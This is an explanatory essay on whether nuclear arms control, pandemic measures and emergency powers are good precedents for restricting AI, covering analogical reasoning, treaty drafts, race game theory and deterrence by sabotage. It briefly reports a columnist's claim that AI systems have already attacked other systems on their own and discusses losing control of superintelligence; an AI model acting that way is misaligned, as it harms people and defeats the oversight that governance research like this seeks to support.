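# Nuclear weapons, pandemics and emergency measures as precedents for restricting AI

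## The comparison and how to judge it

Arguments over whether to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparisons with nuclear weapons, pandemics and the emergency measures of the Covid-19 years. The best-known comparison is in the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement's signatories agreed that keeping AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like the prevention of nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

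More than 300 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to Fortune (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and professors from Chinese universities also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft and Google but none of Meta's leaders.

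The sentence claims less than many readers took from it. Fortune described threats "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics", and the Center's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". But the signatories were ranking the work of reducing each risk, not the dangers themselves. Someone could sign while thinking that AI will probably never kill everyone, that if it did, it would do so in a way unlike any bomb or virus, and that the remedies for bombs and viruses would be useless against it. The signatories shared a judgement that existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) deserves attention of the same order as nuclear war and pandemics.

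The press release went further and used history as evidence. In it Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, recalled that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and he said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war". He used Covid-19 to show that a neglected danger can be real, and nuclear diplomacy to show that a response is possible. History can also show what people give up when they respond to a danger, whether money, liberty or research. Hendrycks left that out, and his critics have stressed it.

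These uses are worth keeping apart because a case that is good evidence for one may be worthless for another. School closures in 2020, for example, may be good evidence about the harms of emergency measures but almost useless for judging whether rival states can agree not to build something.

### From a past case to a present one

Nobody has data on human extinction, so arguments about it rely partly on precedents (past cases that people offer as evidence of what will or can happen in a present one) where other arguments would use statistics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, treats historical comparison, modelling and simulation as proper evidence for policy. The report discusses how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data while governments were deciding what to do about them, and states that the comparison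 is not meant to ascribe the same motives to AI companies. Such a caveat is useful because it shows readers which similarity the argument depends on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of arguments by analogy. Two things are alike in certain respects, and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. An argument from precedent has four steps, which a common argument about AI chips can illustrate.

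1. The past case is nuclear weapons.
2. The shared feature is a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI model needs large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The outcome in the past case was that governments slowed the spread of the bomb by controlling the input.
4. The inference is that governments could slow the spread of the most capable AI by controlling chips.

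The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the argument can fail in two places. The likeness in step 2 may be false or shallow. It may also be real but unrelated to the outcome in step 3, as it would be if alliances, rather than scarce uranium, kept most states from building bombs. The philosopher Mary Hesse called likenesses between the two cases "horizontal" relations and the causal links within each case "vertical" ones. People who argue from precedent tend to concentrate on the horizontal ones. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. The likenesses he listed were all real, but they gave his conclusion very little support because none of them was enough to produce life.

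Likewise, a difference between two cases matters when it affects the link between the shared feature and the outcome. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce inputs. But they point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly, whereas reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border undetected. This difference weakens step 4 but not step 2.

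Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard professors, turned this kind of checking into a routine for officials in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). They complained that advisers jumped straight from a remembered case to a course of action. As Donato (2024) describes the routine in *A Framework for Foresight*, officials first sort what they think about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone suggests an analogy, they write down how it resembles the present and how it differs. May advised them to keep talking if they could not find at least three likenesses and three differences. NASA's history office summarized the book in a one-page outline, which also includes its question about what new evidence would change a presumption.

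Without this kind of discipline, people can use a precedent to support nearly anything. History News Network's *Why We Keep Getting the Lessons of the Spanish Flu Wrong* gives examples from the Covid-19 years. One writer concluded from the 1918 influenza that strict lockdowns had worked best, and another that leaving some schools open had been the key. Neustadt and May had already used that epidemic as a warning, because American officials misapplied its lessons in the 1976 swine flu programme.

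Their success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers examined the analogies that came up, dropped those with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, and kept the one with Pearl Harbor. Kennedy turned against a sudden American air strike on Cuba partly because it would morally resemble that attack. The example is persuasive, but it is a single success from before the routine existed, so it cannot show how well the routine works.

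A full list of likenesses and differences doesn't settle the matter either. Klyman and Piliero list ten likenesses between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features that only AI has, which easily meets May's minimum, and they judge that the differences weigh more. Since the count is even, their judgment rests on two differences that make AI hard to control: private firms in many countries build it, and its models are easy to copy. But on whether rival powers can talk about a shared danger, they rely on the likeness and recommend that the United States and China follow the American and Soviet example. Some uses of the analogy hardly need likeness at all. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found several such uses among 43 works, including warnings about what will not work for AI.

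In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examined whether leaders reason from analogies or only use them to sell decisions. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and concluded that analogies had shaped the choices as well as justifying them. Three analogies could account for what the government did: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain yielded to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia; and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954.

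Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note that President Johnson scribbled to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Once he accepted the analogy, Johnson had answers about what was at stake, what was right, what to do and whether it would work. Senator Mike Mansfield told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich, to no effect. Khong adds that the lesson of Munich rests on a guess that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. Precedents for AI have the same weakness, since "arms control prevented nuclear war" and "lockdowns saved millions" are also claims about what would otherwise have happened. Khong also argues that analogies generally mislead policymakers, because focusing on the similarities leads them to overlook the differences. Vietnam alone cannot show how often this happens, and Khong relies on other specialists' findings for the general claim.

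### The cases that nobody counts

People remember the missile crisis and Vietnam for how they ended, and choosing cases by their outcome is an old mistake in political science. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) demonstrates the problem with real data. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept labour under tight control, so the scholars inferred that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth (an r² of 0.56). Across the larger sample it accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed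 labour just as often. Geddes argued that the five success stories could never have supported the theory, though she did not claim to have refuted it.

Someone who studies only the technologies that governments restricted can't tell which features led to restriction, because unrestricted technologies may share all of them. Similarly, a critic who collects only emergency measures that outlived their emergency can't tell how often such measures persist. How much this selection matters depends on the claim. One government that gave up a weapon it could have built is enough to refute the claim that governments never do so, even if the case is hand-picked, but it doesn't show how often they do.

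Some cases cannot enter the sample at all. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even a data set covering every existing country can mislead if the thing under study also affected which countries survived. The problem is worst with extinction, because nobody would be left to look back. If the chance of a war that kills everyone had been 1 percent a year since 1945, the chance of getting through eighty years would have been about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 92 percent. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one, and even this assumes that somebody could have observed the other result. Any historian who checks will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was, and philosophers disagree about how far this cancels the evidence. The difficulty is smaller for harms that leave witnesses. A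 limited nuclear exchange or a severe pandemic would have left people to record it, so whether one happened is still evidence of how likely it was.

### Feasible and proportionate

A restriction is politically feasible if governments or companies can adopt it, the people it binds obey it, and it stays in force as long as the danger requires. A restriction can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a moratorium (a declared temporary halt to a kind of research or development) might pass unanimously but fail because one laboratory cheats, or it might hold for only a year when the danger lasts thirty years.

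Few precedents are evidence on all three, and on duration they can support opposite conclusions. An emergency power is legal authority that a government holds only while an emergency is declared, so something has gone wrong if it outlasts the epidemic, whereas a weapons ban has failed if it lapses after a few years. People who criticize lingering emergency powers and people who want a lasting weapons ban are both interested in how hard it is to end a restriction once it exists.

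A feasible restriction may still be a bad one. Courts in many countries test measures that limit people's rights for proportionality. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim and is suited to it, whether a milder measure would have done as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. Economists compare expected cost with expected benefit. On their test a measure passes if

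p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm without the measure, r the share of that probability that the measure removes, L the loss if the harm comes, and C the expected cost of the measure, including lost freedom and forgone benefits as far as anyone can value them. The two tests can disagree. A measure may pay for itself many times over and still fail in court because a gentler one would have worked.

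Economists compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a society is taken to be willing to spend to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If there is a 1 percent chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, a programme that halves that chance prevents 5,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the programme is worth up to $50 billion.

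This arithmetic works poorly for extinction. At the same value per life, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would seem to justify spending $80 billion. But the value per life comes from small risks to individuals, and nobody could pay that much for every life at once. The answer also depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

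A fair verdict on a measure depends on what decision-makers knew, or could have found out, at the time. A vaccination campaign may have been proportionate even if the epidemic never arrived, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns, and a reckless measure is still disproportionate if it turned out well. Knowledge also changes while a measure is in force, so keeping schools closed a year into an epidemic needs a separate justification from closing them in the first weeks, when the disease was unknown.

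### Four readings of the record

Four views of this history compete in the argument about AI. Some people think scientists and governments have chosen or agreed not to develop or use things that they could have, and that this can happen again. Others think rivals stop only when each of them fears the outcome for itself. Critics of restriction think fear has mostly produced rules that were too harsh and lasted too long. And some think AI is too different from bombs and viruses for the comparison to be much use. These groups disagree partly about AI itself, but a surprising amount of their disagreement is about the past: why the control of nuclear weapons failed at first and partly succeeded later, whether biologists and states ever gave up research they really wanted to do, whether pandemic restrictions worked and were proportionate, whether emergency powers ended with the emergency, and whether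 anyone has managed to restrict a dangerous technology before a disaster.

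## The view that dangerous technology has been held back before

People who want to restrict AI often start by arguing that a restriction would not be unusual. The best-known version of this argument is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace was responding to people who shared her worries. They had spent years on the hugely ambitious project of making superintelligence safe, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless. Many of them seemed to assume that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to avoid any part of it is futile. Grace replied that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

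Some technologies go unbuilt because they are worthless, and Grace thinks an AI that would probably kill its makers belongs with them. Somebody might build it by mistake, but she sees no deep economic incentive to build it. Since many decision-makers don't see AI that way, she also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, although it might make a country more competitive and no explicit international agreement forbids it.

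Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was eventually developed, so this example shows only that useful technology can be slow to arrive.

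Much of this restraint happened without a treaty. Grace's most everyday example is eating sand, which people everywhere avoid because almost nobody who understands the option wants it. Stigma can have a similar effect, and countries with different cultures have often become similarly cautious without negotiating. On this view, AI development could slow down because many people separately came to think it dangerous.

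AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for harder cases. A case qualifies only if someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three possible cases for AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay.

Solar geoengineering is one technology that has been held back. It would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles spread in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has stopped even small experiments. Nuclear power is another example. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build.

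The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. The ethics boards that review medical research take the blame for harm they allow but get little credit for lives they save. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this caution led to 100,000 to a million deaths during Covid-19. These figures are rough, since the group's summary of the same research mentions only "many thousands".

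In his 2023 summary for AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulations back them up. For example, a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might not have survived the disgrace. But he also thinks public support for the current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken".

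### Precedents for a treaty

Campaigners for a halt want something more formal than a norm. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists treaties that ban chemical weapons and weather warfare and keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, along with a United Nations declaration against human cloning. It gives the number of countries that back most of them, such as 193 for the chemical weapons ban. But signing a treaty is weak evidence that a country will obey it, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and went on developing them.

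The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked out in the most detail what a treaty would contain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, and cited precedents for nearly all of them. They cite the precedents only as evidence that such provisions are politically and practically feasible, and rely on arguments about AI to address whether the provisions would stop superintelligence. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

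Article I of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose commits every party not to develop superintelligence. As a precedent for stopping a weapon before it spreads, they chose the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people permanently and forbids governments to transfer them to anyone. They acknowledge that the protocol doesn't try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. This gap hardly matters for lasers, since a prototype in a laboratory harms nobody outside it. But they think a single prototype of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, so their article also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. The protocol shows that governments will renounce a new weapon early, but it is not a precedent for banning the research behind one.

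Article VII would let inspectors check what AI chips are doing. The precedent is a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each side watch the perimeter of certain former missile factories on the other's territory for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. Similarly, inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside, which gives some clues about what the chips are doing.

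But a missile is a large object that has to leave by the gate, while a chip can run a permitted model one day and help to train a forbidden one the next without moving. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside the building and, eventually, monitoring devices on the chips. The cameras have a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 of them at nuclear sites. The devices have none, and the best versions may need two to five years of development. The missile treaty is still a valuable precedent for the willingness of two hostile powers to let each other's inspectors stand at the gate for over a decade, but its technical method carries over much less well.

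Precedents for separate clauses also don't show that governments would accept them all together. A state that left this agreement would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find.

Supporters of a halt disagree about how many countries it needs. PauseAI thinks a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough at first because everyone else is far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If they are right, the many precedents for restraint by a single country, such as Italy's ban on nuclear power, are of little use.

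### How much people wanted what they gave up

The obvious objection is that the technologies people give up are ones they did not much want. Grace partly raises this herself when, after listing nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, she adds in brackets "or maybe these just aren't useful". The table lists six cases from outside nuclear weapons and biology, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have.

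| What people gave up | How strong the incentive was | Who enforced the limit | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor trials of solar geoengineering | Huge for the world ($1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts), unclear for any one country or company | Climate scientists and environmental groups, mostly without laws | Largely, up to 2023, though a taboo on research papers broke in 2006 |
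| Nuclear power, in some countries | Large ($1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, according to AI Impacts), with much of the benefit spread across the public | Voters, legislatures and safety regulators | For decades in Italy, but France went on building |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate: armies used them heavily in the First World War, but troops can wear protection | Governments, with international inspectors since 1997 | Mostly, but Iraq used them in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s |
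| Blinding lasers | Weak: armies kept lasers for aiming and for disabling sensors | Governments, without inspectors | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Weather warfare | Weak: American cloud-seeding during the Vietnam War had doubtful results | Governments, without inspectors | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Warships above agreed limits | Strong: rival navies had been racing to build them | The naval powers, each watching the others | Until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice to leave |

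The objection is right about lasers and weather warfare, and partly right about gas. Geoengineering and nuclear power are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a country that used them might not have kept all the gains. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and take the blame for any drought that followed. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Countries could certainly have collected some of the gain, since replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

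So a better version of the objection is that people give up things that nobody in particular expects to profit from. The warships are the only case in the table where each party badly wanted the thing for itself, and that limit lasted less than fifteen years. AI resembles the warships in this respect. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI by the time he wrote. One naval treaty is thin evidence, but the other cases in the table don't contradict this version of the objection.

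Grace can reply that how much people want a technology depends on what they believe it will do. If the leaders of the main AI powers became convinced that superintelligence would kill them too, they would not want it. The objection is therefore strong for AI that governments expect to control, and much weaker for AI that they expect to lose control of. Most of the disagreement is then about whether governments can be convinced in time. The table can't help settle that, because in none of its cases did the people holding back think the technology would kill everyone.

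### Studies that include failures

A hand-picked table also can't show how often restraint works. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed both failures and successes, going back to the medieval church's ban on the crossbow. They concluded that success depends on whether countries want control and whether they can make it work. Countries weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and horror alone has often not been enough to secure restraint. Control is more workable when it is clear what is forbidden, when each side can tell whether the others are complying, and when few countries have to agree. These conditions are two analysts' judgements from a varied set of past cases, and nobody has tested them statistically.

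A ban on superintelligence has one clear advantage under those conditions, because few countries can build the most capable models, but it does badly on most of the others. The military value could be enormous, nobody can say exactly which step would be fatal, and rivals would find compliance hard to check. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, but agreements on particular uses might work.

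Treaties in general have a worse record than PauseAI's list suggests. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. In other fields, including security and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. That finding may overstate how much enforcement helps, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to obey.

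Scher and colleagues' draft would let its parties answer a violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The precedents are the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case a strong state attacked a much weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. None of these cases suggests how anyone would enforce a limit on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

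### Whether delay is enough

Grace thinks even an enormous effort could be worthwhile if it slowed AI by only a couple of years. Safety researchers would get more done, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020, and allow more time. The naval treaty was fairly successful by that standard. Grace also suspects that a couple of years is an underestimate, since regulation and public distaste often slow things for much longer.

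Delay can also reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a steady fraction. When opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, engineers learned less, so plants stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. Korzekwa is unsure this would happen with AI, because a company might be able to improve a dangerous system without releasing it widely. He also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Norms that worked as well for AI as they have for nuclear power might therefore not be enough.

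A more recent argument is that AI will become harder to restrain the longer governments wait. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports building the capacity for restraint because making AI safe takes time. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing on his own behalf. He worries that governments can monitor chips much more easily than they can monitor research. As algorithms improve, any chips outside governments' control can do more, which could limit how long an agreement between countries that distrust each other lasts.

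*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the option of restricting AI. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unsupervised. Sixteen leading chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, or in less than fourteen months if it improved sixtyfold a year. The draft restricts research on algorithms for this reason, although Barnett expects such restrictions to be difficult to enforce.

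Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option to restrict AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful could then run it. A government that deleted the model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. These are judgements about a possible future, and they assume that AI would be controlled through computing hardware. Barnett doubts that anyone will know when the last chance to act has passed, so he wants governments to prepare early, while the cost is fairly small.

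If he is right, the older cases make restraint look easier than it would be for AI. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, more than twenty years after their first reactors opened, and their government could still shut the plants. A government could not shut down an AI model in the same way once strangers had copied it.

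## The view that rivals stop only when each fears the outcome

Some students of nuclear history think competing powers accept lasting limits only once each believes that winning the race would ruin the winner too. They would not be surprised that the naval treaty of 1922 failed to last.

Boudreaux and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued for a version of this in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). As Hatz summarizes their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI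 stability" would be and what they would gain by holding back together.

The claim that rivals stop only when each fears the outcome is too strong for arms control in general. The major naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in 1922, though none of them thought a bigger fleet would destroy its owner. The claim is more plausible for a technology that each side expects to decide the whole contest.

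In September 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth applied two Cold War images of shared fear to AI in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Either could kill the other, but only by risking its own life. The strategist Thomas Schelling later imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because the fire would kill them both, but either can behave in ways that make an accident more likely. Kluth thinks the second image fits AI better, because AI systems have already attacked other systems on their own.

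He pairs each image with a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two partners separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't, and if neither swerves they crash. A player who is sure that the other won't cooperate should therefore betray in the first game and swerve in the second. The scorpions don't really fit the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that game leaves out the danger to the attacker.

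### A race in numbers

A game with invented numbers shows how that danger affects the decision to race. Two powers each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. If either races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that takes 100 from each. The table gives one power's expected payoff.

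| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 − 100p |
| Race | 10 − 100p | 4 − 100p |

When p is zero, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A side that races gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back.

A small danger does not change either power's choice. If the rival holds back, racing is better as long as 10 − 100p is more than 6, or p is below 4 percent. If the rival races, racing is better by 4 whatever p is, because the danger is there anyway. So below 4 percent, each power should race regardless of what it expects the other to do. At 3 percent, both race and each can expect only 1.

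Above 4 percent, a power does better by holding back if its rival does too. If p is 10 percent, a lone racer can expect 0, compared with 6 if both hold back. But a power that expects its rival to race will still race, since it can then expect −6 instead of the −10 it would get by holding back. Both holding back and both racing are now stable, because neither power gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Kluth hopes the United States and China will come to play it, with the benefits of AI as the stag.

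Shared fear has therefore turned a problem of temptation into a problem of trust, and the game shows how much trust it takes. Holding back always costs 4 compared with racing, and it avoids the expected loss of 100p only if the rival holds back too. If q is the probability that the rival does so, holding back is better when

p × q > 4 percent

If the danger is 5 percent, a power has to be more than 80 percent sure of its rival. At 10 percent it has to be more than 40 percent sure, and at 50 percent, 8 percent is enough. Greater fear makes up for less trust, which is a good reason to take the view seriously.

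But both powers have to fear the outcome before either will stop. Suppose one puts the danger at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. The first will race whatever the other does, and the second, if it knows this, will race too despite its greater fear. Convincing the leaders of only one country would therefore not prevent a race in this game.

The choice also depends on how bad losing would be. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, then at a 10 percent danger a power must be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 40 percent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable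 chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

The game assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a lone racer brings a 2 percent chance of disaster and two hurried racers bring 10 percent, the game becomes Chicken. Each power does better to race if its rival holds back (8 rather than 6), but to yield if its rival races (−2 rather than −6). Each then wants the other to believe that it will never yield, because fear makes one of them stop and the more reckless one wins.

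### Close rivals and safer systems

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built a fuller model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). It combines the nuclear arms race, in which states weigh power against catastrophe, with the race for a patent, in which success is uncertain and the first to finish has the advantage. Hatz reports that in this model closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

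The second result sounds perverse, but a simpler version of it appears in the small game. Suppose engineers reduce the danger of racing from 5 percent to 3 percent. At 5 percent, two powers that trusted each other would both have held back and faced no risk. At 3 percent they both race, so the world is more dangerous even though each attempt is safer. If both sides are already racing, safety research is still worthwhile, since any reduction in the danger is then pure gain.

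*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In its laboratory game, players who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Players also reacted to their opponent's last move, so individual risk preferences alone don't explain the results.

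This is in some tension with the idea that close rivals are dangerous, because a long lead leaves somebody far behind. Perhaps laggards gamble only while they still have a chance of catching up. Laboratory players are also a poor stand-in for governments. Still, the experiment gives a leading country some reason to doubt that pulling further ahead would make a race safe.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

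Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a way around the problem of trust. Hendrycks had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the halt. And without a way to check that others were complying, each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

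They propose that states rely on the threat of sabotage instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

1. A state discovers, through spying, that a rival is racing towards superintelligence.
2. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone. Either way the state's survival is at risk.
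3. The state therefore prepares to disable the project. It might begin with hackers or insiders who quietly spoil the training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply by computer, and as a last resort bomb the building or threaten other targets.
4. The rival foresees all this and doesn't race, since somebody would wreck the project before it finished.

In the game, a power that raced could no longer count on a payoff of 10, and one that held back would not have to settle for 0. The proposal could therefore work even on leaders who think AI is perfectly safe, as long as they believe the threat of sabotage. That is an advantage over waiting for everyone to fear superintelligence.

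Hendrycks and colleagues think AI data centres would be hard to protect from attack. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want new data centres built far from cities, and a clear understanding of which projects count as threatening, so that nobody attacks a building that only runs consumer services. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but it would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show what its chips are doing is less likely to lose them to an attack.

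### Whether the threat would work

Mutual assured destruction deterred states from using nuclear weapons, but the superpowers still built tens of thousands of warheads under it. A closer precedent for the proposal is an attack on a rival's weapons programme before it succeeds, and the record there is discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

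*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past acts of sabotage against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. None of these was a peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed equal, and the same is true of the precedents for enforcing a treaty on AI. The paper adds that a standoff over AI would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could sabotage them.

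It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes the country's position in the world. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the strategic value of AI grows gradually, with no such threshold. A state that waited for an unmistakable sign of superintelligence might therefore act too late, while one that responded to every advance would attack constantly.

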